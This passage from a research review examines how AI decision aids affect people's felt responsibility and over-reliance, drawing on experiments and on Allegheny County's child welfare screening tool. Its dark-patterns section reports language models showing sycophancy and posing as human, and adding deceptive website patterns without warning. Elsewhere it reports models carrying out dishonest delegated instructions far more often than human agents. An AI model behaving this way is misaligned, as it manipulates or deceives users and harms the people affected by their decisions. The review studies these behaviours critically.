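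The paper contains two inconsistencies. According to the abstract, participants' judgements of the AI's responsibility did not change between conditions, but the results section reports a significant overall difference, and a significant one between the single-action and six-action groups. The counts of rejected options don't match either. The figures by condition are 22, 11, 6 and 11, which add up to 50, while the discussion gives 44 out of 2,800 decisions. (A total of 2,800 fits ten decisions by each of the 280 people recruited, not by the 274 analysed.)

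Neither problem affects the main finding, which is statistically very strong. The inconsistent ratings of the AI do weaken a further conclusion, that participants treated it as a moral agent. Faas and colleagues draw this conclusion because participants held the AI as responsible as its developer in every condition. Even if those ratings were stable, participants who agreed that "the system was responsible for the crash" may have meant only that the system caused it, as one might say of faulty brakes.

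### Giving an instruction to a computer

When a caseworker clicks "Stop payment", she gives an instruction that the software carries out. Didion and colleagues studied this arrangement in two small online experiments.

The analysis of the first experiment included 35 participants. A key press caused a beep, then a synthetic voice announced a direction and a square moved that way. In some rounds participants chose the direction with an arrow key, and in others they pressed the space bar and the computer chose at random. Participants underestimated the time between their key press and the beep, which suggests a feeling of agency. They judged the time between the beep and the voice about correctly, and overestimated the time between the voice and the movement. Choosing the direction themselves made no difference to these estimates.

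The second experiment, with 47 participants in the analysis, used a more purposeful task. A ghost-shaped character moved left or right and gained or lost ten points, and the voice responded to the key press without a beep in between. Participants again showed binding between their key press and the voice, but none between the voice and the character's movement. This time Didion and colleagues also asked how far participants thought they had caused the movement. Participants mostly said they had caused it when they had chosen the direction, and mostly said they had not when they had pressed the space bar. But choosing the direction did not change their time estimates.

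Neither experiment tested confirming a preselected answer, which falls somewhere between pressing the space bar and pressing an arrow key. The caseworker knows what her click will do, unlike participants who pressed the space bar, but she didn't choose the answer herself the way the arrow-key participants did.

The binding result is harder to apply because the interval that Didion and colleagues used to test agency over the outcome began with the computer's voice, and the participant did nothing at either end. They also had no comparison group that moved the character directly, so their results can't show how much the computer reduced the feeling of agency. For that comparison, they cite a 2012 experiment by Coyle and others, in which a little help from a computer left users' sense of agency intact but a lot of help reduced it, even when the help got users what they wanted.

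### Orders and military decisions

Similar effects occur when people act through other people. Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018), in *Only giving orders?*, studied people who give commands and people who receive them. Didion and colleagues summarise the findings as showing that people can feel more agency over an outcome when they act themselves than when they tell someone else to act. If so, part of the apparent effect of computers may come from delegation in general.

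In *The effect of military training on the sense of agency and outcome processing* (2020), Caspar and colleagues applied the method to military personnel, because civilian volunteers may be used to more autonomy. Participants either decided freely whether to give another person a painful shock or followed an order from a ranked officer or a civilian. The researchers collected time estimates after each action and a rating of responsibility for the whole episode, because the two may capture different levels of the experience. Experiments on decision screens rarely combine the measures in this way, and hardly any involve physical pain.

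In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), which Faas and colleagues cite, Salatino, Prével, Caspar and Lo Bue had military cadets play drone operators who decided whether to attack. Advice from an AI influenced the cadets' decisions in morally difficult situations. The cadets rated themselves as less responsible when an AI advised them, but their time estimates did not show a matching loss of agency. Didion and colleagues' second experiment found the reverse pattern, in which participants' judgements stayed high while their time estimates indicated a loss of agency. A researcher who used only one of these measures could reach opposite conclusions about similar tools.

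### Accepting responsibility without acting on it

Ryad Titah's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes two studies of what leads drivers to take back control from self-driving cars. In the first, people who trusted the system more were less likely to keep track of what was happening around them, which they would need to do to take over. Respondents generally said they accepted responsibility when operating such a car, but their sense of agency did not significantly influence whether they intended to take over when something went wrong.

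The results don't quite support Titah's inference that many users may feel encouraged to shun the responsibility to intervene. Respondents said they accepted responsibility, the outcome measured was an intention rather than an observed takeover, and a non-significant result can mean that the study was too small or the questions too crude to detect a link. The studies do raise doubt about remedies that appeal only to conscience. A caseworker could sincerely accept responsibility for every stopped payment, yet trust the risk score and go on confirming whatever the screen has selected.

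### Cheating through a machine

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments in this area, which looks at dishonesty. In studies 1 and 2, participants privately rolled a die ten times and earned one to six US cents per roll, depending on the number reported. Some reported the numbers themselves, and others instructed a machine to report for them. The researchers varied how participants gave the instruction.

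| Method | What participants did | Honest | 95% interval, study 1 | 95% interval, study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own report | Reported each roll | 95% | 90–98 | 93–99 |
| Explicit rules | Stated what to report for each of the six numbers | about 75% | 67–81 | 67–84 |
| Training data | Picked one of three sets of example reports: honest, partly dishonest or always six | about 50% | 43–60 | 37–58 |
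| Goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% | 8–19 | 10–25 |

Study 1 randomly assigned 597 people to the four methods. In study 2, which had 801 people, those offered a machine could decline it. About half did, whichever method they were offered. The study 2 rates for the machine conditions cover only people who delegated, but they are close to those in study 1.

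Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by suggesting that people avoid some profitable lies because they don't want to see themselves, or be seen, as dishonest. Writing the rule "if the die shows 2, report 6" makes the lie explicit, but participants who turn a dial towards profit can tell themselves that they never asked for a lie, because the machine works out how to produce it.

The methods differ in how easily participants could count as honest. On the dial, only one of seven positions qualified, so people who clicked at random would have been counted as honest about 14% of the time, close to the observed rate. But random clicking can't fully explain that rate. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, between a third and a half of the dishonest participants chose full cheating.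 That is at least twice the share that random clicks would produce. Köbis and colleagues also got the same main findings when they analysed the reported numbers directly and when they relabelled the dial.

A stronger objection is that none of this measures felt responsibility. Köbis and colleagues recorded what participants asked for and inferred how much cheating troubled them. They also asked exploratory questions about moral emotions at the end, but found no clear interpretation of the answers. If the dial worked by easing people's consciences, we might expect some sign of it in those answers. Their explanation also doesn't easily account for the drop in honesty from 95% to 75% under explicit rules, which they had not expected. Those participants had to spell out every lie, so they could hardly claim not to know what they were asking for. They may have found it easier to cheat by setting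 a policy in advance than by misreporting a number they had just seen, which would be a different mechanism.

The results therefore show that interface design can greatly change what people are willing to request, but they are only indirect evidence that it changes how responsible people feel.

The participants also differed from caseworkers in that they gave instructions for their own profit. A caseworker receives a recommendation and gains little from the outcome. The participants were more like a manager who tells a vendor to "reduce overpayments" and leaves the software to decide whose money to stop.

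In study 3, 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human agent and a machine. By their own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for cheating, and there was no evidence that they asked the machine to cheat more than the human. In study 4, participants reported earnings on which they owed a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. They wanted machines to declare 82.9% of their income and human agents to declare 85.0%, a small but statistically significant difference. Moving from written rules to a dial had a far larger effect than moving from a person to a machine. But human agents often refused to cheat, carrying out roughly 25% to 40% of the fully dishonest instructions, compared with about 60% to 95% for language models such as GPT-4.

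Results from other games are mixed. In *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, participants divided ten dollars between themselves and a recipient and could involve ChatGPT in the decision, although doing so took longer. About 35% involved it, and they gave the recipient significantly less. Because they chose to involve it, they may have been less generous to begin with. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2022) found that delegating to artificial agents led to more cooperative behaviour in a game where a group has to contribute enough money to avert a shared loss. The incentives may explain the difference, since a selfish player in that game risks losing along with everyone else.

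### When a computer shares the decision

Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018), in *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, came close to testing Cummings's idea that a computer can dilute responsibility the way another group member does. Their laboratory experiment used a version of the dictator game, in which one player decides how much money another receives.

In the first version, one player chose between an equal split, worth €10 each, and an unequal split that gave the player €12 and the recipient €2. In the second, two people made the decision, and the unequal split took effect only if both chose it. In the third, a computer replaced one of the two people. Participants knew that it picked the unequal split as often as human players had in earlier sessions, so they had the same reason to expect that choice from the computer as from a person. Before learning the outcome, they rated their responsibility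 and guilt on sliders from 0 to 100.

Replacing the human partner with a computer had no significant effect on responsibility, guilt or choices. According to the highlights of Kirchkamp and Strobel's published article, *Sharing responsibility with a machine*, selfish choices were fairly rare among people who decided alone and more common among those who shared the decision with a computer, much as they were with a human partner. The experiment therefore contradicts the idea that computers are especially good at relieving people of responsibility, but it is compatible with Cummings's suggestion that they do so about as well as a colleague would.

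The finding changed between versions of the paper. In the abstract of a 2017 conference version, Strobel and Kirchkamp reported a "strong treatment effect on perceived responsibility". They reported no effect in the 2018 version, whose abstract doesn't mention the change, or in the 2019 abstract. A result this unstable shouldn't be given much weight as evidence for either side.

The computer in this game also lacked most of the features that worry critics of decision screens. It gave no advice, was not presented as an expert and preselected no option. Participants could guarantee the fair outcome by choosing it. By contrast, a caseworker who sees a "high risk" label is working with a system that appears to have information she lacks.

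### Responsibility assigned by observers

People who judge a decision from outside may see responsibility differently from the person who made it. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) asked 1,801 people to consider a bank employee who processes loans with either an AI or a colleague. An internal audit finds that the team has made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, but participants weren't told which member of the team caused it. Some participants judged an employee in the story, while others imagined being the employee.

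The table gives the responsibility that participants assigned to the employee on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Study | Employee judged | Paired with AI | Paired with colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Oneself | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| 2, serious harm | Another person | about 65 | 51.4 |
| 2, minor harm | Another person | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| 3 | Oneself | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| 4 | Another person | 64.1 | 55.1 |
| 4 | Oneself | 55.6 | 45.3 |

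In every comparison, the employee bore more responsibility when teamed with an AI. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this to perceived autonomy, meaning that people see the AI as bound by its instructions and the human as free to question it. In study 2, differences in perceived autonomy accounted for about 5 of the 12 points separating the two kinds of team. The researchers also tested and rejected two other explanations, that working with an AI threatens people's self-worth and that people see it as having less of a mind. They did not preregister the studies, so readers can't check the analyses against a plan made in advance.

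Most of these figures come from sliders that divided responsibility between the two team members. An answer of 65 means that the respondent gave the employee a larger share than the AI, but it doesn't measure how much responsibility the respondent thought there was to divide. Someone who thinks software can't be responsible for anything would move the slider towards the human even if they didn't think the human was especially culpable. The slider in study 1 ran from "I am not responsible" to "I am responsible", which is closer to an absolute measure, and the effect was smallest in that study.

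People may judge responsibility by how much freedom to choose they perceive. That would help reconcile these results with the drone experiment, where support from an AI could make people feel less responsible. The bank scenario leaves the employee's powers vague, so readers can assume that she could overrule the AI, whereas a drone overseer with one button can see that she has almost no discretion. This would also help explain why a caseworker who felt little responsibility for a stopped payment can still get most of the blame at an inquiry.

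In Study 4, participants assigned 64 points to somebody else who worked with an AI and 56 to themselves in the same position. The gap was about as large when the colleague was human, so the AI did not create it. Participants also only imagined being loan officers, which does not reproduce what a loan officer feels after making a real mistake.

Other studies show that observers sometimes blame the AI. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, found that people saw even basic AI assistants as sharing responsibility with their users, while still strongly regarding them as tools. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (2024) found that people blamed an AI more when they perceived it as having a mind. Its scenarios describe violations by the AI itself, such as exposing children to violent videos, with no human teammate to share the blame. That may be why perceived mind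 mattered there and not in the bank studies. Observers can also object to using a computer at all. In an experiment by Gogoll and Uhl that Kirchkamp and Strobel describe, participants could hand a decision affecting a third party to a person or to an algorithm that copied human behaviour. Only about 27% chose the algorithm, and impartial observers rewarded delegation to a person more, whatever the outcome.

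### Volunteers, questionnaires and missing victims

Most of the direct evidence about felt responsibility comes from self-reports, often responses to a single statement. "I was responsible" can mean that I caused the outcome, that it was my job to prevent it, or that I deserve blame. Participants may also give the answer that makes them look decent, since they risk nothing by doing so when no employer or court will read it. Intentional binding avoids this problem by using people's estimates of the time between an action and its effect, but it works over intervals of less than a second. It therefore can't measure how a caseworker feels when a family misses its rent weeks after her click.

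Many of the participants were online volunteers who had never done the job they were simulating. The drone overseers handled ten flights, whereas a benefits official may handle thousands of claims over several years, and could become indifferent to them or learn to distrust the software. Professional training and the prospect of discipline might make people feel more responsible, while a long queue might make them feel less so. It therefore isn't clear whether the volunteers' answers overstate or understate how responsible professionals feel.

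The experiments also caused little real harm. The drone and the loan applicants were imaginary, and cheating at dice cost the researchers a few cents. In the dictator game and the tax game, a recipient or a charity could lose real money, and Caspar's participants could cause real pain, but none of these participants used a screen that recommended what to do to someone. If how responsible people feel depends on how serious the stakes feel, these experiments can't show how an official reacts when the person affected could lose their income.

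An agency could test whether a screen's design changes how responsible caseworkers feel by randomly assigning them to two versions of it and asking them a week later whose decision each proposal to stop a payment had been. Researchers can't ethically stop real payments for an experiment, so a second official would check every proposal before it took effect.

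## Experiments on which interface features raise over-reliance

Experiments on over-reliance mostly measure how often people follow wrong advice, rather than how responsible they feel. A caseworker can feel fully responsible for stopping a payment and still stop the wrong one. Participants monitor a simulated cockpit, judge loan applications or estimate car prices, and the researchers include deliberate errors in the recommendations. By changing one feature of the display and keeping the rest the same, they can test whether that feature makes people follow more of the errors.

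### A recommendation or the gauges alone

Research on automation bias usually starts from *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), which reports the gauge-watching experiment that Cummings cites. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment with the same design. The results also appear to be the same, judging by the figures in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000).

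Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of about eight minutes on a desktop computer. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, pressed a button when a gauge entered its red zone, and pressed another when their aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and the map never were. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction at six others.

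Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%). Only 23% followed all six, so Cummings's figure of 39 participants out of 40 seems to include everyone who followed at least one.

The aid still improved overall performance. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. An agency that tracked only total accuracy might never notice that the aid had introduced a new kind of mistake.

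The 65% has no comparison group, because students without the aid had no wrong instructions to follow. The experiment therefore can't show whether the same warning would have done less harm if it had given information instead of an instruction. Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, made that comparison with 27 pilots who flew simulated approaches in icing conditions. Nine had no aid, nine saw the system's assessment of the icing, and nine saw an instruction on how to respond. Both kinds of aid helped when they were accurate. When the system was wrong, pilots with an aid did worse than those without one, and instructions did more harm than assessments. Groups of nine are small, but the result suggests that "declared income doesn't match tax records" may be a safer message for a caseworker than "Stop payment".

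Skitka also asked the students whether the aid had allowed them to "off-load responsibility". Those who agreed more strongly missed more events (a correlation of 0.44) and followed more wrong instructions (0.66). But they answered after the flights, so students who had relied on the aid throughout may have been describing what they did.

### From students to pilots

Professional pilots made mistakes similar to those of students with no flying experience. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the computer falsely reported an engine fire. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down, although the researchers had reminded them of five other indicators they could check. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the computer's message alone wasn't enough to diagnose a fire.

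Mosier, Skitka and Heers, writing in the International Journal of Aviation Psychology, also report that pilots tended to "remember" seeing expected cues that had not been there. If the same happens in a benefits office, a caseworker could sincerely tell an inquiry that she had checked the income records when she hadn't. Making some of the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. However, pilots who felt accountable, whether or not the researchers had made them so, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. That finding came from a later analysis of the data, and careful pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

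Later research also distinguished several ways users come to follow a wrong instruction. They may not look at the contradicting information, may look at it and discount it, or may look at it without taking it in. Putting the evidence next to the recommendation would help users who never look, but might not help those who do.

### Preselected and prefilled answers

Aviation Today mentions a separate study of an automated checklist that resembles a prefilled form. Only 25% of pilots using a paper checklist shut down an engine, compared with 75% of crews whose checklist automatically sensed the aircraft's state. The article doesn't give the number of crews or the details of the emergency, so the result shows that the type of checklist was associated with very different decisions, but not how many of them were wrong.

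Most research on preselected answers concerns people's choices about themselves. In an online experiment in *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Johnson and Goldstein asked people whether they would be organ donors. 42% agreed when they had to opt in, compared with 82% when they had to opt out. The experiment did not measure over-reliance, because the question had no correct answer, but the default nearly doubled the rate of agreement without any claim that a system's answer was better.

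Benefits screens usually preselect the answer the system recommends, so the influence of the preselection is mixed with that of the recommendation. To separate them, researchers would have to show one group of caseworkers a "high risk" label with "Stop payment" already selected, and another group the same label with neither answer selected. If both groups wrongly stopped the same number of payments, clearing the preselection would not help, and the agency would have to look at the label.

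### Explanations beside the recommendation

Designers often add explanations, hoping users will notice when a recommendation rests on bad reasons. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) tested this form of explainable AI (XAI) with 306 people who decided on ten loan applications. Participants first made their own decision, then saw the AI's advice and decided again. The AI was right in seven cases out of ten.

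One group saw the advice without an explanation. Another had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including a ranking of the features that most influenced the AI and a tool for changing an applicant's details to see whether the advice changed. The remaining three groups got the same explanations through a chat window. Two of the chats were scripted, and one steered participants back to the criteria they had used in their first decision. The third chat ran on the language model GPT-4 and let participants ask questions in their own words.

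| Display | Kept a correct first decision when the AI was wrong | Switched to the AI's answer when it was right and they were wrong | Final accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 57% | 35% | 62% | 22 min |
| Dashboard | 29% | 50% | 65% | 34 min |
| Scripted chat | 23% | 60% | 67% | 52 min |
| Scripted chat about the user's criteria | 26% | 52% | 64% | 45 min |
| Chat with GPT-4 | 11% | 48% | 63% | 62 min |

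The first column of percentages shows relative self-reliance, a measure that Schemmer and colleagues introduced. It fell significantly with every form of explanation. People who saw only the advice gave up a correct decision a little less than half the time, while those with the dashboard did so about 70% of the time. Every explanation group also switched to correct advice more often than the advice-only group, but the difference was significant only for the first scripted chat. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out, and final accuracy did not differ significantly.

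These percentages are imprecise because the AI gave wrong advice on only three applications. Each participant had at most three chances to stick with a correct decision against wrong advice, and fewer if any of their first decisions on those applications were wrong. But the researchers assigned people to the displays at random, and the gap between 57% and 29% is large. This is good evidence that explanations can increase over-reliance, at least among volunteers deciding on imaginary loans.

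Spending more time didn't prevent over-reliance either. Participants with the dashboard took 50% longer than those without explanations, yet they were more easily persuaded to abandon a correct answer. The minutes an agency's staff spend on each claim therefore don't prove careful oversight, because staff could be spending that time being persuaded.

### Two proposed paths from explanation to error

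Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, propose that explanations can backfire by making an AI seem transparent. Users would then see the AI as more competent and more responsible for the outcome, and either belief would make them more likely to accept wrong advice. If the effect through responsibility is real, it would connect over-reliance to the weakened sense of responsibility that Cummings worried about.

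To test the theory, Matschak and colleagues recruited 200 people through Prolific. Each participant judged whether twelve cars were worth more or less than $15,000, and the researchers counted how often the AI's advice led participants to change their answer. For 102 participants, the screen also showed how a few of the car's features had influenced the AI's estimate. The other 98 saw no explanation. The researchers altered the AI's input data so that half its advice was wrong, and they never told participants how well they were doing.

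After the last car, participants rated the AI's transparency, its competence and its responsibility for the outcome. The researchers then fitted a statistical model linking the explanation to these ratings, and the ratings to the number of "wrong switches", in which participants abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one.

| Link in the model | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Explanation shown → AI seems transparent | 0.19 |
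| AI seems transparent → AI seems competent | 0.80 |
| AI seems transparent → AI seems responsible for the outcome | 0.66 |
| AI seems competent → more wrong switches | 0.27 |
| AI seems responsible → more wrong switches | 0.33 |

All five links are statistically significant, so both paths appear in the data as the theory predicts. But the researchers randomised only whether participants saw an explanation. Every link after the first is a correlation, and people who found the AI transparent may have differed from the others in ways unrelated to the display.

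A simpler test is to compare the people who saw explanations with those who didn't, and this gives the theory little support. Seeing an explanation had a correlation of only about 0.10 with trust in the AI's competence, with the responsibility participants gave it, and with wrong switches. In a sample of 200, a correlation has to reach about 0.14 to be significant at the 5% level. The paper's figures imply that people who saw explanations made about 0.3 more wrong switches each over the twelve cars, when the average was about one, but chance could easily produce that difference.

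The wording of the questions is a further problem for the responsibility path. One statement was "I feel that this outcome is largely due to the AI's estimation". Someone who had changed three answers to match the AI would have good reason to agree. Their rating would then be a result of the wrong switches, but the model includes it as a cause. Skitka's question about off-loading responsibility has the same weakness.

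Matschak and colleagues also report that transparency directly reduces wrong switches (coefficient −0.26), but only when the model holds trust and responsibility constant. In the raw data, people who found the AI more transparent made slightly more wrong switches. Ratings of transparency and competence were also closely correlated (0.77), so any estimate of the separate effect of either is fragile.

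The experiment therefore supports both paths as associations among participants' answers and behaviour, but doesn't show that explanations start either one. Its result is compatible with the loan experiment's much larger effect because the displays were so different: the car participants saw a small static chart, while the loan participants had five kinds of explanation to explore. The loan participants may also have been more reluctant to reject advice they had spent so long studying.

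### Chat or dashboard

The loan experiment also compared chat with a dashboard. Participants kept a correct decision 11% of the time with the GPT-4 chat, significantly less often than the 29% with the dashboard. The two scripted chats did not differ significantly from the dashboard, so putting explanations in a chat window was not enough to lower the rate.

Something about the language model raised over-reliance, but the experiment doesn't show what. It could have been the freedom to type any question, the fluent, tailored answers, or fatigue, since participants spent almost twice as long on the task as dashboard users. They didn't learn more from the conversation. When asked which features mattered most, they matched the AI's actual weighting less well than every other group that received explanations. The researchers added the GPT-4 group after preregistering the study, so this comparison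 needs replication more than the others do.

Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, had 134 people who make decisions in industry solve three manufacturing problems of increasing difficulty, using either a dashboard or a language-model chat. Those with the chat found the work less demanding overall and finished the easier tasks faster, but both advantages shrank as the problems got harder. Neither format was consistently more accurate.

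The experiment measured reliance only by asking participants whether they would rely on the system for later decisions, and they did not prefer the chat as their sole basis for deciding. The dashboard contained no AI, so the experiment couldn't compare how often the two groups accepted wrong AI advice. For a benefits agency, the more relevant result is that a chat can make a decision feel easier without making it more accurate.

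### Confident and humanlike wording

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, isolated the effect of wording by having 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine began its answers with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with it less and got more questions right, apparently because they accepted fewer of its wrong answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that wasn't statistically significant.

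A confident tone can lead people to accept errors they would otherwise question. The result for humanlike wording is more surprising because the version in which the system spoke as "I" offered more protection. A first-person voice may make whatever it expresses more persuasive, including doubt. If so, an assistant with a first name and a friendly tone would be most dangerous when it always sounds certain.

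### Advice from an algorithm or an expert

In all these experiments, the advice came from a machine. In *Human AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested whether it matters if the advice comes from a machine or a human. They showed participants a prediction about a teacher's performance that other evidence contradicted, and told some that an algorithm had made the prediction and others that a human expert had.

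Participants were no more inclined to follow the algorithm's advice than the expert's, and a second study gave the same result. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc report this as no evidence of automation bias, but Skitka compared people who had an aid with people who had none, while they compared two sources of equivalent advice. If both groups followed bad predictions far too often, but at similar rates, their comparison would still show no difference. The finding counts against the idea that people defer more to advice because it is labelled as an algorithm's, but it doesn't show that officials avoid following wrong advice.

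The second study also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants more readily accepted a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence, and it occurred equally with algorithmic and human advice.

An overall acceptance rate can hide such a pattern. For example, caseworkers who accept 60% of wrong recommendations to stop a payment might be accepting 50% of those about two-thirds of claimants and 80% of those about the remaining third. The finding also complicates one remedy for screens that show the claimant only as a reference number. Adding a name and a photograph might make the stakes feel more real, but it would also supply the cues that stereotypes depend on.

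A third study repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants. Again they followed the algorithm no more than the expert, but this time they showed no sign of selective adherence. The study took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory outcomes. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but they had no comparison data from officials before the scandal. Professional training could also explain the difference, as could a wish to look unprejudiced so soon after the scandal.

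### Dark patterns in conversational AI

When a chatbot writes its own replies, the manipulation can be in the text rather than in a button. *Generative Artificial Intelligence & Conversational Agents* (Zinke-Wehlmann, 2026) reviews 28 studies of dark patterns and conversational AI. Some tested how the models behave and others tested how people respond to them, and the two kinds of result are easily confused.

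Kran and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark that tests language models for six behaviours: favouring the developer's brand, trying to keep users engaged, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), posing as human, producing harmful content, and "sneaking". Krauß and colleagues (2025) asked language models to create websites without requesting any manipulation. The websites consistently contained at least one deceptive pattern, such as a hidden opt-out, and the models gave no warning about it. An agency that uses AI to build its case-management screens could therefore introduce deceptive patterns unintentionally.

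Ersoy and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents, rather than people, as website users. The agents often fell for misleading buttons and hidden consent mechanisms, and more capable agents were more vulnerable. The weaker agents seemed to avoid these features mainly because they didn't get far enough into the site to encounter them.

None of these tests measures how often a person gives in. A model might flatter its users in half its replies while they ignore it, or flatter them rarely but when they are undecided.

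The review describes less evidence about users. Alberts and colleagues (2024) found that people described conversational agents as pushy, mothering, passive-aggressive or playing on their emotions. These are reports of how an interaction felt, and someone who notices that a chatbot is pushy may well resist it. In a study of news chatbots, participants were significantly more likely to adopt biased or malicious narratives from a chatbot than from an equivalent static article. This is the closest of these results to over-reliance because it shows a change in what people accept, although news readers aren't making decisions about other people.

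Sycophancy would be particularly hard to detect with the usual experiments. The loan study could count abandoned decisions because the AI's advice was fixed in advance and sometimes contradicted the participant. A sycophantic assistant might agree with a caseworker's mistaken suspicion as soon as she typed it. With no disagreement to resolve, she would not change her mind, so her relative self-reliance could not be calculated for that claim, even though the assistant had reinforced her mistake.

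### Batch approval, mild labels and unequal effort

The experiments on advice did not test several features of the caseworker's screen. None of them let participants approve a whole list of recommendations with one click, compared a mild label such as "Adjust entitlement" with a plain one, or made rejecting advice more work than accepting it. The drone study did vary the removal of options, but its AI removed only unsafe actions, whereas the benefits screen lacks a button that a careful caseworker would need.

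These experiments are hard to apply to batch approval and mild labels. In Skitka's cockpit experiment, each wrong instruction appeared on its own, with the correct reading on the same screen. A caseworker who approves forty claims with one tick may see no evidence for any of them, so the 65% figure from that experiment can't serve as an estimate for batch approval. A mild label leaves the advice and the evidence unchanged, so if it increases wrong stops, it probably does so by making the decision feel less serious. That effect may be hard to detect in experiments with imaginary loans or car prices, where very little is at stake.

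## Observation of officials who work with algorithmic scores

Researchers cannot deliberately put errors into real reports of child neglect, as they can with imaginary loan applications. To see how officials treat wrong scores at work, they have to rely on accidental errors, agency records and permission to observe officials in the office. All of these have been available to researchers studying child welfare screening in the United States.

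### A fault at the Allegheny hotline

In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced a risk-scoring tool, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, at its child welfare hotline. When a teacher or relative reports a concern, a call screener gathers information about the family and recommends whether to "screen in" the report, which means sending someone to investigate. A supervisor makes the final decision. The tool uses public records, such as earlier reports and criminal history, to estimate two risks for each child: that the county will remove the child from home, and that someone will report a concern about the child again. It converts each estimate into a score from 1 to 20 and displays the highest score.

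If any child's removal score is 18 or more, the screen adds the label "mandatory screen-in". Despite the name, staff can still close the report without an investigation, but only with a supervisor's approval. Following the label needs no approval, so the design makes it easier to follow the label than to override it.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied the tool's first 17 months, when many of its scores were wrong because live database queries returned zeros for some inputs. This left parts of a family's history out of the calculation, but staff could still find the correct history in the county's database. They screened in 66% of the reports that carried the mandatory label, but only 57% of those that carried it by mistake. They also seemed to notice when a score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they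 screened in almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that staff who are free to contradict a score can limit the damage from technical faults.

### Missing warnings and false warnings

The same team, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, later published a stricter analysis under the same main title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. They sorted 10,946 reports by whether the label appeared and whether it would have appeared with correct inputs.

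| | Label shown | Label not shown |
|---|---|---|
| Label correct | 891 | 1,958 |
| Label incorrect | 41 | 8,056 |

The fault hid 1,958 warnings and created only 41, so the evidence about missing warnings is much better. Staff screened in the highest-risk reports about equally often with and without the label. After investigating reports whose scores were too low, the county was more likely to offer the family services or reopen an old case than after investigating comparable reports with correct scores, which suggests the investigations were justified. The fault did not occur at random, so these families may have differed from the rest in ways the analysis misses, but staff clearly weren't just following the scores.

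The false warnings are more worrying. If the first analysis had a similarly small group of them, the gap between 66% and 57% is only about four reports. Detecting automation bias also requires a different comparison, between wrongly labelled reports and similar reports that had no label. When Fogliato and colleagues made that comparison, the odds of an investigation were about 2.4 times as high for the wrongly labelled reports (p = 0.02). They call this result non-significant because they had set a threshold of 0.01, but it would be significant at the more common threshold of 0.05. Investigations of these families were also less likely to lead to services or a reopened case. Staff may therefore have doubted wrong labels more than correct ones and still followed too many of them.

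The fault also accidentally tested the effort asymmetry. It removed the label, and with it the need for a supervisor's approval, from 69% of the reports that should have had both. If the approval rule had pushed staff to investigate, they should have investigated fewer of these reports, but they didn't. Most of the reports still had fairly high scores, and staff could see the family's history, so the label may have added little. An approval rule probably matters more when staff are unsure, as they may have been with the 41 false warnings.

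### Five years later in the same office

For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors at the hotline. The hotline had used the tool for about five years by then.

The observations help explain how staff catch errors. In one case, the score seemed high mainly because of a child's father, but the call screener knew he was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another, the score was low because the tool had no information about the visiting relative whose behaviour had prompted the call. Staff also discounted high scores that they attributed to separated parents repeatedly reporting each other.

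But some staff said they sometimes accepted the score against their own judgement. They had attended or heard about monthly meetings where an analytics team discussed how often staff overrode the mandatory label. They didn't know of any official limit on overrides, but believed they had exceeded an unspoken one in some months. One said, "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool".

Staff who overrode the label also had to type an explanation, much like the caseworker who wants to continue a payment on the hypothetical benefits screen. The tool's designers meant this step to prompt reflection, but staff who accepted the label could skip it. Staff found it tedious and doubted that anyone used what they wrote. Some who got a reply said it only explained why the score was right. They believed they disagreed with the tool less often than before, partly because they had given up on improving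 it.

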